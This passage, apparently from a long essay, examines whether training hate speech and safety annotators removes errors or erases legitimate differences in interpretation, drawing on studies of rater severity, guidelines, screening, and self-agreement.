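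Different thresholds can lower agreement even if two annotators rank the posts in the same order, from mildest to worst. Suppose a strict annotator labels 30 of 100 posts as hateful, and a lenient one labels only the worst 10 of those 30. They agree on 80 posts and would agree on 66 by chance, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66), or about 0.41.

Language testers have studied this difference for decades and call it severity. Their annotators, called raters, score essays and spoken answers against written criteria and are trained much as content annotators are. Cushing Weigle (1998), in *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, followed 16 raters of English placement essays at UCLA, eight experienced and eight inexperienced. Before training, the inexperienced raters were harsher and less consistent. Training narrowed the gap and made most raters more consistent with themselves, but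 significant differences in severity remained. Cushing Weigle concludes that training is better at making a rater's scores predictable than at making different raters give identical scores.

Eckes (2005), in *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, measured how large the remaining differences can be. TestDaF is a German language test for foreign students who want to enter a German university. Its raters were experienced teachers who had gone through training and certification, and the test's organisers monitored them regularly. Eckes used a Rasch model, which puts examinees and raters on one scale. In outline:

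log-odds of the higher of two neighbouring scores = examinee's proficiency − rater's severity − difficulty of the criterion − threshold between the two scores

In the writing section, 29 raters scored 1,359 examinees. The most severe and most lenient raters were 4.26 units apart on this scale. For the same essay, the lenient rater's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores were therefore about 70 times the severe rater's. Nearly all raters were nonetheless consistent in their overall scoring, although many were unexpectedly harsh or mild on particular criteria.

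Eckes found that correcting for these differences in severity would have changed the level given to 13.5% of examinees in writing and 17.1% in speaking. One examinee, whose two raters included the harshest in the group, averaged 4.33, just short of the top level. The corrected score of 4.65 was high enough to reach it. Eckes had no untrained raters for comparison, so the figures measure how much difference remained after training, not how much training had removed.

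Disagreement of this kind seems to be greatest when raters must interpret what they see. Eckes cites a meta-analysis of 79 studies in which differences between raters accounted for 37% of the variation in ratings, and for 49% when the rating required inference. He also quotes the language tester McNamara's advice to train raters for internal consistency, but otherwise to "accept variability in stable rater characteristics as a fact of life" and compensate for it afterwards. An organiser who knows that a rater is harsh can adjust that rater's scores. A hate speech project that takes a majority vote makes no such correction, so the label for a borderline post may depend on which annotators received it.

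Research on job appraisal gives more favourable results for training, but it usually measures accuracy, meaning closeness to scores set by experts, rather than agreement between raters. The standard method is frame-of-reference training, in which a trainer explains what good and poor performance look like on each dimension, has the raters practise on an example, and then explains the score each dimension should have received. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, updated an earlier meta-analysis with over four times as many studies and found that this method improves accuracy, though more on some measures than on others. Raters who all move towards the same scores will normally agree more with one another too, but this definition of accuracy assumes that the experts are right.

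According to *Rater training*, a study of which parts of the method work, earlier experiments lacked rigorous control groups, which made it easy for training to look effective. Repeated practice ratings still improved accuracy when compared against a more demanding control group. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity of technical skill assessments*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training, then had them assess trainees stitching and tying knots. Training had no significant effect on the four assessment tools. A trial of this size could miss a moderate benefit, and surgeons may already share a standard for a good knot. Still, the trial shows that even a well-regarded method does not always increase agreement.

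### How long the effect lasts

Bayerl and Paul warn that the effects of training may wear off, but they base this on earlier work, not on their own 96 studies. They cite research on ratings of language proficiency in which the effects might not last long. They also cite an experiment on judging how nasal a voice sounds, in which highly experienced people, with or without the training, were more reliable than trained beginners. That result is stronger evidence that experience helps than that training fades, because the experiment compared different people and did not follow the same people over time. They advise projects to measure agreement repeatedly and retrain annotators at regular intervals.

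Agreement may fall only slightly after training over a single labelling job. The annotators in the defence mechanism project had a kappa of 0.667 in their last training round and 0.639 over the 200 conversations of the main task. However, in the main task they started from labels that software had suggested, which could have raised their agreement.

Differences in severity between raters appear to last much longer. Eckes cites a study in which they persisted in groups of raters over three years. Annotators on a research dataset may finish before their training fades, but content moderators can apply the same policy for years. If their thresholds last as long as those of language raters, a platform would have to keep retraining them just to maintain agreement.

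## How does training bring annotators together?

Training can bring two annotators to the same label in at least four ways. It can give one of them knowledge they lacked, change the question they answer, teach them which answer the project expects, or replace one of them. All four can produce the same agreement score, but they differ in which readings are lost.

In *Quantifying the impact of context on the quality of manual hate speech annotation*, Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak (2022) asked people to label YouTube comments, including "Take your country back my fellow citizens!" Of the two annotators who saw that comment on its own, one chose "violent", the label for inciting physical violence, and the other chose "acceptable". Suppose a project trains such a pair until both label the comment "violent".

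| What training did | What happened to the annotator who chose "acceptable" | That annotator's own view afterwards | What the dataset loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied knowledge | Learned that the comment comes from an aggressive thread on a populist channel | The comment incites violence | Only a misunderstanding |
| Changed the question | Learned that the guidelines count calls to seize a country as violent | It is an ordinary political slogan | A reading, because nobody asks for it |
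| Gave feedback | Was marked wrong on similar comments and now gives the expected answer | Could be either | Possibly a reading, and any sign of whether the annotator was persuaded |
| Screened annotators | Failed the qualifying test, so someone else labelled the comment | It is an ordinary political slogan | This reading, and the same person's readings of every other comment |

Projects usually combine several of these, so their agreement scores seldom show which one did the work.

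### Supplying missing knowledge

An annotator who doesn't know what a comment is replying to has to guess at part of its meaning. Ljubešić and colleagues measured how much the surrounding conversation helps. Their ten annotators were master's students in Ljubljana who had each labelled about 52,000 comments in earlier projects. They labelled 10,759 comments from videos about COVID-19 on a four-step scale: acceptable, inappropriate, offensive and violent. In the first round they read whole discussion threads. Two weeks later the group labelled the same comments in isolation and random order. Two people labelled each comment in each round, and nobody labelled the same comment twice.

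The annotators' median alpha was 0.617 with context and 0.582 without it, so context removed only about a twelfth of the disagreement as alpha measures it. Eight of the ten annotators agreed better with their colleagues when they had context. The gain was clearest for replies, where the median rose from 0.548 to 0.600. For comments that opened a thread, it rose from 0.607 to 0.617, which was not statistically significant. This pattern fits the idea that context helped by supplying missing information, since a reply depends more on what came before it.

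Context sometimes changed the labels without changing agreement. Both annotators who saw "Good time to disinfect the room with a bomb" on its own called it acceptable, while both who saw it under a video of the US president meeting members of Congress called it violent. Another comment said that the "deep state" needed to be purged. Without context, one annotator called it acceptable and one offensive, while with context, one called it offensive and one violent. The labels were more severe with context but no closer together.

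The gain may have been modest partly because the annotators already shared most of the relevant knowledge. They were experienced and came from the same small country and similar degree courses. In another experiment, researchers added explanations of hate speech terms to posts for annotators who might not know them. Agreement between people from the targeted groups and people outside those groups rose by up to 11.3% on average, and the outsiders' labels moved towards those of the targeted groups. If the outsiders simply hadn't known the terms, the change in their labels didn't erase a considered reading of the posts.

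However, *Hateful Word in Context Classification* (2024) reports that a word's dictionary sense does not always determine whether people find its use in a sentence hateful. Two annotators may know what a word means and still disagree about whether the person using it is being hateful.

### When information comes with a recommended answer

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tested whether annotators label a tweet differently when they learn that it is probably in African American English. In this dialect, "I saw his ass yesterday" can mean "I saw him yesterday". Three separate groups of crowd workers labelled a sample of 1,351 tweets, with five people per tweet in each group. One group saw only the tweets. Another also saw each tweet's likely dialect, inferred by software, and the third also saw the author's likely race, inferred from the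 dialect. Everyone judged whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone.

| Answered "yes" about tweets in African American English | Tweet only | With likely dialect | With author's likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to you | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |
| Could be offensive to anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced how often workers thought a tweet could offend someone, but only the information about race significantly reduced how often they were offended themselves.

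Workers may not simply have corrected a misreading of the dialect, because Sap and colleagues gave them more than information. They told workers in the dialect group that certain words "are considered harmless in African American English". In the race group, the instructions included sample posts by Black authors with the answer "not toxic" already filled in. The researchers also warned workers that they might limit future work for anyone whose answers were very different from those the researchers were looking for. Some workers may therefore have learned about the dialect, while others learned which answer the researchers wanted. Sap and colleagues add that a wish not to seem prejudiced could have influenced the answers.

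The experiment also doesn't show that the information made workers agree more with each other. Sap and colleagues report agreement for the experiment overall (76% of pairs on the question about anyone, 74% on the question about oneself), but they don't compare agreement between groups.

Later work suggests that unfamiliarity with the dialect is only part of the explanation. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that annotators' own race did not affect how they rated posts in African American English, contrary to the researchers' expectations. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate such posts as toxic. Someone with those beliefs may understand a tweet and still object to it. If a project persuades that person to label the tweet harmless, it overrides their view, however objectionable, rather than filling a gap in their knowledge.

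### Asking a different question

Detailed guidelines change the question annotators answer from "is this hateful to you?" to "does this meet the criteria?" Röttger and colleagues found much higher agreement on the second question, but each annotator answered only one of the two, so their experiment can't show whether the people who applied the criteria still held their original views.

*Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020) describes a scheme that avoids the term "hate speech". In a pilot with 24 annotators, one group decided whether each comment was hate speech as defined in the Maltese Criminal Code, while the other answered a series of narrower questions, such as whether the comment was negative, whether it targeted a minority or its members, and whether it contained a suggestion or a threat. The researchers then counted a comment as hate speech if it met all of these conditions. Fleiss'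 kappa was 0.54 in the first group and 0.69 in the second, so the narrower questions removed about a third of the disagreement relative to chance.

The researchers chose this design because annotators might have different thresholds for calling something hate speech. Annotators keep those thresholds, but the researchers no longer ask about them. If an annotator considers a sneering remark about migrants to be hate speech, but it contains neither a suggestion nor a threat, she can answer every question honestly and the project will still record the remark as not hate speech.

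Someone still has to set the threshold, and under such a scheme it is the person who writes the guidelines. In *Hate Speech Criteria*, Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022) list five matters to settle:

- which groups can be targets
- whether socially dominant groups count
- whether it matters who is speaking
- what kind of negative reference to the group is needed
- what possible consequences the words must have

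Khurana and colleagues classify "They should lock you up!" as a threat but not hate speech, even if the person addressed belongs to a targeted group, because nothing in the words connects the threat to the group. Adding a slur against the group makes it hate speech. For attacks on a dominant group, they offer three options: never count them as hate speech, always count them, or count them only under stricter conditions, such as when they call for violence. Three projects could each choose a different option and train their annotators to near-perfect agreement, yet label the same insult differently. Khurana and colleagues also doubt that guidelines can remove subjectivity entirely. They aim to confine it to borderline cases, and note that even courts struggle to interpret hate speech consistently.

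Annotators can separate their own reaction from a wider standard, at least when asked about both. In the experiment by Sap and colleagues, workers who saw only the tweet were much more likely to say that it could offend someone than that it offended them. But applying a standard may also change a person's own views, which Ross and colleagues suspected had happened to participants who read Twitter's definition. If a project records only whether posts meet its criteria, its labels don't show whether annotators still disagree privately.

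### Learning the expected answer

When annotators compare their labels with gold labels, they may learn why the guidelines lead to a particular answer, or they may learn only that posts of a certain kind get a certain label. Either way, they will give the same answers on familiar posts. As Sang and Stanton point out, testing people against a gold standard assumes that each item has one correct label. On that assumption, every difference from the gold label is a mistake to correct.

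Feedback aimed at recurring differences is especially likely to correct differences in interpretation along with mistakes, because both can be systematic. For *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators looked for arguments with an unstated premise in political tweets. Each labelled a practice batch alone, and the lead expert then gave feedback, concentrating on systematic errors. This is sensible if an annotator has misunderstood the guidelines, but an annotator who consistently finds an implied premise where the expert finds none could be misapplying a rule or could know something about the political background that the expert doesn't.

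Some teams repeat practice until agreement is high enough. For *HateDay* (2024), a hate speech dataset covering several languages and countries, three annotators per language or country labelled 100 posts, then repeated the exercise until their agreement score (alpha) reached 0.7. Reaching that threshold doesn't show whether annotators have come to understand the guidelines or have learned to anticipate one another. With only 100 posts per round, a team that keeps trying will also sometimes pass by luck.

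An experiment on job appraisal gives the clearest evidence that greater agreement can occur without greater accuracy. In *Rater training*, McCusker and Hauenstein (2017) separated three parts of a standard training programme: the teaching content, practice ratings, and feedback on the practice. Repeated practice made ratings more accurate, and feedback increased that benefit. The teaching content raised agreement between raters but improved accuracy no more than the control condition did.

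Training can increase agreement without improving accuracy, because people can converge on a wrong answer. Suppose experts give an employee a score of 5, and two raters give 4 and 6. Each rater is one point off. If training leads both to give 4, they agree perfectly, but their average error is still one point. Someone who measured only agreement would conclude that the training had worked.

*Differentiating Rater Accuracy Training Programs*, a master's thesis from Virginia Tech, also found that feedback without a lecture improved some types of accuracy. Accuracy in such studies usually means closeness to expert scores, which makes the result less reassuring for hate speech than for job appraisal. In job appraisal, there may be good reason to think the experts are right about how well someone performed. But when a post is ambiguous, annotators could also get closer to the gold label by becoming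 good at predicting the expected answer. We don't know how much this happens in hate speech projects, since neither study used hate speech or tracked annotators' private views.

Pay gives annotators a reason to predict which label the requester wants. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, describes workers in the Global South who do this and suppress their own cultural understanding because they may otherwise go unpaid. Such a worker can disagree with a label and still give it every time. The review does not measure how common this behaviour is, but it suggests that feedback from someone who controls a worker's pay may have a different effect from feedback in a classroom.

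Disagreement can also lead a project to change its guidelines. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a procedure in which experts label chatbot answers to create a gold set for calibrating automated judges. The experts are meant to apply the standards, not redefine them, and a senior expert settles individual disputes. But if raters keep disagreeing about a standard, the team revises its definition or rating scale. Annotators who have learned to give the expected answer reveal fewer of these disagreements, so a flawed guideline may stay in use longer.

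### Removing people who disagree

A qualifying test can raise agreement even if nobody learns anything. Suppose eight of ten candidates call a borderline post hateful and two do not. Of the 45 pairs of candidates, 29 (64%) agree. If the gold label is "hateful" and the other two fail the test because of answers like this one, all 28 remaining pairs agree.

OpenAI used a test of this kind for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the company hired about 40 contractors to write and compare answers. OpenAI screened candidates partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75%. It wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful answers.

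OpenAI also hired a second set of labellers from the same suppliers without screening them. The screened labellers agreed with each other less often (72.6% of the time) than the unscreened ones (77.3%), perhaps because agreement with researchers was only part of the screening test, or because people who are sensitive to different groups' preferences notice more to disagree about. OpenAI did not set up the two groups as an experiment on screening, so the gap may have other causes, such as the screened labellers' onboarding and long involvement in the project.

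*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of how developers train models on human feedback, describes it as standard to check whether labellers agree with one another and to keep only those who agree closely with experts. One team began with a group of "super-raters" who matched the experts, then expanded it step by step. A group that grows this way will tend to keep the experts' readings.

The large laboratories may now choose labellers quite differently than OpenAI did in 2022. Research projects from 2025 and 2026 vary in how they select raters. The *HarmThoughts* team turned away candidates who fell short, the *MENLO* team retrained them, and Alim and colleagues' test removed no one. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* selects raters for their professional record, such as academic tenure or decades of covering a subject as a journalist. These raters don't have to agree in advance, although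 people with the same professional training may share assumptions.

Screening also removes people whose labels contain little information. For *SessionIntentBench* (2025), a dataset about online shoppers' intentions, the researchers excluded workers who overwhelmingly favoured one option. One chose the same answer for 5,540 of 7,644 questions, about 72%. They reasonably took this as a sign of low engagement, since the questions varied. The same rule would be riskier for hate speech, because an attentive person with a high threshold for calling something hateful may also give almost every post the same label.

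One annotator can change the agreement score considerably. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, exact agreement on whether stigma was present fell from 62% in one round to 39% in the next, when a new annotator joined. Dropping the newcomer would probably have restored much of the agreement, whether the newcomer was careless or had recognised stigma that the others overlooked.

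Context raised agreement in the YouTube study although the same ten people took part in both rounds, so Munir and colleagues go too far when they write that high agreement scores require projects to eliminate divergent annotators or labels. Their concern fits screening better than training in general, because screening can exclude a reading before the project records any labels.

Researchers now apply similar tests to language models that might replace human annotators. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes one such test and simulates two groups of people who disagree about the right label. A model that follows the larger group usually passes, but when that group dominates the pool, a model that follows the smaller group rarely does, even though it represents real annotators faithfully. *AltRA-Test* recommends other versions of the test for researchers who want a model to represent each group.

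## Is what disappears error or interpretation?

Before training, annotators disagree partly because they make mistakes and partly because they read posts differently. There is good evidence of both, but much less about which of the two training removes. An agreement score can't show this, whichever of the four routes led the annotators to agree. Researchers also need to know whether each annotator's labels follow a pattern, whether the annotator would give them again, and whether the annotator would still defend them.

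### Mistakes, unclear rules and different values

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of disagreement about whether a chatbot's output is safe and recommends a different response to each.

| Source | Example | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| Operational failure: an annotator misunderstands the task or carries it out wrongly | Judging the user's message when the question was about the chatbot's reply | Better training and quality control |
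| Policy ambiguity: the wording of the rules leaves room for interpretation | A ban on "offensive language" that doesn't mention quoting it for teaching | A clearer policy |
| Value pluralism: annotators hold different views of what is harmful | One person finds a joke about a religion harmful and another doesn't | Deliberation about how to include both views |

Of the three causes of disagreement, only operational failure is annotation error, and Oesterling and colleagues recommend training only for that one. But training can produce agreement in all three cases. If a trainer tells everyone to label quoted slurs unsafe, agreement will rise even though the written policy is still unclear. If the trainer does the same with the joke about religion, the label records one side of a dispute about values.

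Ambiguity and differing values are also hard to tell apart. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a policy that a model should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". The wording is vague, but anyone who makes it precise has to choose whose idea of freedom or equality to use.

Difficulty doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* distinguishes between inconsistent labels caused by a demanding task and disagreement about what a writer was implying. An annotator may understand the task and the rules, have no strong view, and still answer inconsistently because the judgment is hard.

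### Fitting rules to each rater's labels

To find out why annotators disagree, Oesterling and colleagues tried to work out each person's rules from the labels alone. They didn't ask the annotators, because explanations take time to collect and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision.

Their human data came from DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), a dataset of conversations in which users try to provoke a chatbot. In the part they used, 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations, for a total of 43,050 ratings. The dataset also includes gold labels from safety experts and the raters' demographics.

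The researchers first compiled a list of features a conversation might have, such as the user asking for advice or the chatbot changing the subject. A language model then recorded which features were present in each conversation. For each rater, an algorithm looked for a short set of rules that reproduced that person's labels. An invented example might be:

unsafe if (the user makes a false claim AND the chatbot changes the subject) OR (the reply contains a slur)

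The model predicts that this rater will call a conversation unsafe if it matches either rule, and safe otherwise. The researchers fitted the same kind of model to the experts' labels and looked for rules that a rater had and the experts didn't. Each rater saw each conversation only once, so a single odd label could be a slip. A rule that fits several conversations is more likely to reflect something consistent about the rater.

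This comparison showed that some raters called conversations unsafe when the user behaved badly, even if the chatbot answered safely. Oesterling and colleagues count this as an operational failure because the task was to judge the chatbot's reply.

Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject. Suppose a user says something hateful and the chatbot responds with a cheerful remark about the weather. The experts labelled such replies safe, but some raters labelled them unsafe because the chatbot had neither refused to engage nor corrected the user. Oesterling and colleagues think this view has merit, since the policy doesn't make clear whether changing the subject is an adequate response. They found a similar dispute over follow-up questions, which the experts accepted but some raters saw as inviting the user to continue.

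If a project trained these people to match the experts, their agreement with the gold labels would rise. The training would correct the mistake of those who had judged the user, but it would also remove a reading that the researchers themselves consider reasonable, which is that the chatbot should have objected.

### Differences between groups of raters

Oesterling and colleagues also fitted rules to the majority label within each gender, age, education and ethnic group. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot talked warmly about the wonders of nature, then asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated raters labelled the reply unsafe, perhaps because it could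 pass for medical advice, while those with a high school education or less labelled it safe.

To check that such rules described real differences, the researchers took the conversations that one group called unsafe and another called safe, and counted how many matched a rule found only in the first group. These distinctive rules tended to apply where the groups disagreed, though less so in some comparisons. In comparisons between White raters and other groups, for example, the rules were often just another way of describing conversations on which both groups agreed.

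These results show that differences between raters can follow a pattern, but they don't show how common each source of disagreement is. Oesterling and colleagues say that "some" annotators judged the user, without giving a number. They tested the method's accuracy mainly on language models, not on people. Across two datasets, the rules reproduced 71% to 83% of five models' labels but caught only 47% to 78% of the replies the models had labelled unsafe. In a more controlled test, the researchers told one model to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted rules correctly revealed the difference.

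The researchers also used their own judgment to sort disagreements into mistakes and ambiguities. They acknowledge that the rules show who disagrees about what, but not why. For example, a rule might show that a rater flags conversations with hostile users, but that rater may have misunderstood the question or may believe that a friendly reply to a hostile user is itself unsafe. The researchers do not claim that demographic identity causes a rater's views, and a group's majority label hides disagreement within the group.

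### The parts of a label

Survey researchers have long dealt with a similar problem. Someone who watches three hours of television a day may report two hours in one survey and four in the next. Chew, Eckman and colleagues apply this way of thinking to annotation in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026). A simplified version of their model is:

label = item + annotator + item-by-annotator + noise

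Suppose annotators rate how hostile posts are from 0 to 10, and one of them gives a joke about immigrants an 8. The rating might break down like this:

| Part | What it means | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Item | The average rating this joke would get from many people | 5 |
| Annotator | This person usually rates posts a point higher than others do | +1 |
| Item-by-annotator | This joke bothers her more than her usual strictness would predict, because she has heard it used as abuse | +3 |
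| Noise | She was tired and rated it a point lower than she normally would | −1 |

Language testers call the annotator part severity. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, the newcomer found stigma more than twice as often as either colleague. That is a large difference in severity, but a single round of labels can't show whether it would last.

Other ratings can reveal the item and annotator parts. Averaging many people's ratings of the joke gives roughly 5, and comparing this annotator's ratings of many posts with other people's shows that she is a point stricter. That predicts a rating of 6, which leaves 2 points unexplained. A single rating from her can't show whether those 2 points are a personal reaction of 3 and a slip of −1, or no personal reaction and a slip of 2. Hiring more annotators doesn't help, because each one adds a new personal reaction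 and slip.

If she rates the joke several more times, without remembering her earlier answers, the slips will tend to cancel out. Her average will settle near 9, which shows that her personal reaction is worth about 3 points. Researchers therefore need repeated labels to separate readings from noise. When the labels are simply "hateful" or "not hateful", the sum is how likely an annotator is to choose one of them, but the same problem arises.

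### How much disagreement is stable?

A hypothetical example shows what can be learned by having annotators label the same posts twice. Suppose two annotators each have a settled answer, hateful or not hateful, for every post, but occasionally give the other label by mistake. Their mistakes are independent and equally frequent. Before training, each annotator gives a post the same label both times in 90% of cases, and the two agree with each other in 75% of cases.

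On posts where their settled answers match, they will agree as often as one annotator agrees with herself, which is 90% of the time. On posts where their settled answers differ, they will agree only if exactly one of them slips, which happens 10% of the time. If *d* is the share of posts on which their settled answers differ, then:

0.75 = 0.90 × (1 − d) + 0.10 × d

d = (0.90 − 0.75) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.19

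After training, the annotators agree with themselves 95% of the time and with each other 90% of the time. The same calculation gives (0.95 − 0.90) / (0.95 − 0.05), or about 0.06.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Self-agreement | 90% | 95% |
| Agreement between annotators | 75% | 90% |
| Posts with different settled answers | 19% | 6% |
| Disagreements per 100 posts where settled answers differ | 17 | 5 |
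| Disagreements per 100 posts caused only by a slip | 8 | 5 |

Training raised agreement between annotators from 75% to 90%, removing 15 disagreements per 100 posts, about 12 of which came from stable differences. If annotators had agreed with themselves on 78% of posts before training instead of 90%, the same rise would have come entirely from fewer slips, because stable differences would have affected about 5% of posts before training and 6% afterwards.

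The calculation depends on assumptions that may not hold. Annotators who remember their earlier answers will look more consistent than they are, and a real change of mind will look like carelessness. Mistakes may also not be independent, since well-disguised sarcasm can mislead both annotators into agreeing on a wrong answer.

### Annotators often disagree with themselves

Real annotators can be much less consistent than those in the example. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, had people label hate speech twice. They also varied whether people read it in English or German, because earlier research suggested that offensive phrases seem weaker in a second language. Contrary to their expectation, changing the language did not make the labels less stable, but average self-agreement was still only 74.5%.

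A later experiment, reported in *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023), produced almost the same figure. Sixteen crowd workers labelled 50 items for each of four tasks, then labelled them again two weeks later. The tasks were to judge whether a text was offensive, what its sentiment was, whether one sentence followed from another (entailment), and whether a word referred back to something (anaphora).

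| Task | Agreement between annotators | Self-agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Offence | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Anaphora | 76.2% | 80.5% |

The offence task had two labels, so the formula from the constructed example roughly applies. It gives stable differences between annotators on about 12% of the texts, and instability would account for about 70% of their disagreement. On these figures, most of the disagreement in this small experiment did not come from settled readings.

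It would be wrong to conclude that most of it was error, however, because the researchers deliberately chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so many were probably borderline. A careful person can find a borderline remark offensive one week and harmless the next. Training that person to choose the same label every time doesn't erase a settled reading, but the dataset no longer shows that the remark was hard to judge.

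Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use annotators' agreement with themselves and with each other to tell subjective items from ambiguous ones. If annotators are consistent with themselves but disagree with each other, the item is probably subjective. If they are inconsistent in both ways, it is probably ambiguous, or the annotators are careless. To test this, two researchers classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their classifications had no significant relationship to the agreement figures (p = 0.26). But the two researchers barely agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.26 for the offence items and 0.02 for anaphora, so the test may have failed because their classifications were unreliable, and not only because the idea was wrong.

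Annotation projects seldom collect the data needed for such comparisons. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported self-agreement. Most of those studies repeated items within a single session, when people may still remember their first answers.

### Stable misunderstandings

Even if annotators give the same answers on a retest, the differences between them could be errors rather than interpretations. An annotator who misunderstands an instruction will usually misunderstand it again two weeks later. A DICES rater who thought the task was to judge the user would have high self-agreement and differ consistently from raters who understood the task. In the constructed example, that rater's mistakes would be part of the 19%.

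Chew and colleagues illustrate the problem with two annotators who both consider sarcasm offensive, one of whom regularly misses it. She labels "Whatever you say, boss" not offensive both times she sees it. Her label is stable, but it doesn't express her own standard, and she would probably change it if someone pointed out the sarcasm. A third annotator might notice the sarcasm, consider it harmless, and also choose "not offensive" both times, but that label would reflect a different reading of the comment.

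To tell error from interpretation, a researcher has to ask annotators for their reasons. Chew and colleagues used the VariErr dataset, in which four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, and explained each label in writing. Two months later, the annotators reviewed everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. An annotator who rejected her own earlier label had judged it to be a mistake.

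The model estimates a chance of about 7% that a typical annotator would reject one of her own labels. A typical label had about an 18% chance of differing from the consensus. If both estimates are roughly right, annotators stood by more than half of the labels that differed from the consensus, even if every label they rejected was one of these. But the 7% estimate is very uncertain because there were only four annotators, with a plausible range of about 2% to 21%.

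The odds that a label departed from the consensus were about nine times as high for ambiguous items as for other items. Yet annotators were somewhat less likely to reject their own labels on the ambiguous items, as we would expect if people had defensible readings of them. The link between ambiguity and departing from the consensus is partly circular, because the researchers identified ambiguous items from the annotators' own answers.

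Chew and colleagues also examined who approved whose labels. Reviewers approved about 90% of them in a typical case, and the variation around that figure had several sources:

| Source of variation | Variance | What it may reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | 1.16 | Some people approve labels more readily |
| Item | 0.94 | Some items are hard for everyone |
| Pairing of reviewer and original annotator | 0.23 | Some people find each other's reasoning convincing |
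| Original annotator | 0.02 | Some people's labels are more convincing in general |

They conclude that the disagreement is better described as stable differences between people than as errors around one correct answer, but their results are mixed. They had proposed that, if each person had their own truth, the variances for original annotators and for pairings would be much larger than the variance for items. Both were smaller. The largest variance was for reviewers, some of whom were stricter than others. The pairings also include people reviewing their own labels, so part of the pairing variance may come from people finding their own reasoning convincing.

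Chew and colleagues note that two people who consistently approve each other's labels may share a perspective, but they may also use the same shortcut, have the same expertise, or have learned from the same guidelines and training examples. Training can therefore create stable patterns as well as remove them. The study used a task about logic, and the balance between mistakes and differences in interpretation could be quite different for hate speech.

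### Is less than a quarter of disagreement error?

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) write in *Position* that in two datasets of people's preferences between chatbot answers, fewer than 25% of disagreements should count as pure annotation error. If the rest were legitimate, any training that removed most disagreement would have to remove some legitimate differences.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied why people prefer different answers, using two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of answers, while in HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer. The researchers looked at cases where annotators favoured different answers, leaving out those where everyone's preference was slight. They listed ten causes of disagreement based on 100 such cases from each dataset, and three of them then classified 50 new cases from each.

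The most common cause of disagreement was length, which played a part in 38% of cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, when asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one chatbot wrote 356 words and another wrote 53. Annotators also differed over layout, how to interpret vague requests, and whether and how a chatbot should refuse. Zhang and colleagues report that factors like these influenced more than 75% of disagreements.

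The study couldn't measure how often careless or confused annotators caused disagreement, because none of its ten causes covers them. The remaining 25% therefore isn't necessarily annotator error. The list of causes does include a category called "errors", which covers 14% of cases in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, but it refers to mistakes in the chatbots' answers. Two annotators might prefer different answers because one noticed a false statement and the other missed it or thought it unimportant.

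One disagreement could also have several causes, and the researchers inferred these from the answers without asking the annotators for their reasons or having them choose again. If one answer is much longer than the other, people may disagree because they like different lengths, but one of them may also have skimmed the long answer. Zhang and colleagues do show that there were usually reasonable grounds for disagreeing. But that doesn't establish the figure of under a quarter, which shouldn't be used to estimate how much disagreement training can safely remove.

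### Do guidelines change how groups differ?

Comparing large groups of annotators partly avoids the problem of noise, because random mistakes tend to cancel out in a group's average. If two large groups consistently label the same items differently, the cause is probably something other than random mistakes.

Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, tested whether such differences depend on the guidelines. They recruited 1,013 Americans in four groups: liberal women, liberal men, conservative women and conservative men. Each person received one of four guidelines at random and used it to decide whether each of about ten sentences on cloning or the minimum wage contained an argument. Two of the guidelines accepted an opinionated claim as an argument, while the other two also required supporting evidence or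 reasoning. One person from each group labelled each of the 600 sentences under each guideline, so every sentence received 16 labels.

The gaps between groups varied widely with the guideline, and more demanding guidelines did not consistently produce larger gaps. Conservative men disagreed most with the other groups. A project can therefore widen or narrow these gaps just by rewriting its definition, before it trains anyone.

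Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues also found much lower agreement across groups than earlier studies had reported for these guidelines, and suggest that the groups interpret guidelines differently. Inexperience may also explain part of the drop, since the annotators were crowd workers who read a guideline and began labelling. In the original work on one guideline, two experts reached a kappa of 0.721, while two non-experts reached only about 0.4.

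A new definition doesn't guarantee agreement either. *Harmful Language Datasets* (2023) reports that agreement remained very inconsistent when annotators relabelled existing data under alternative definitions.

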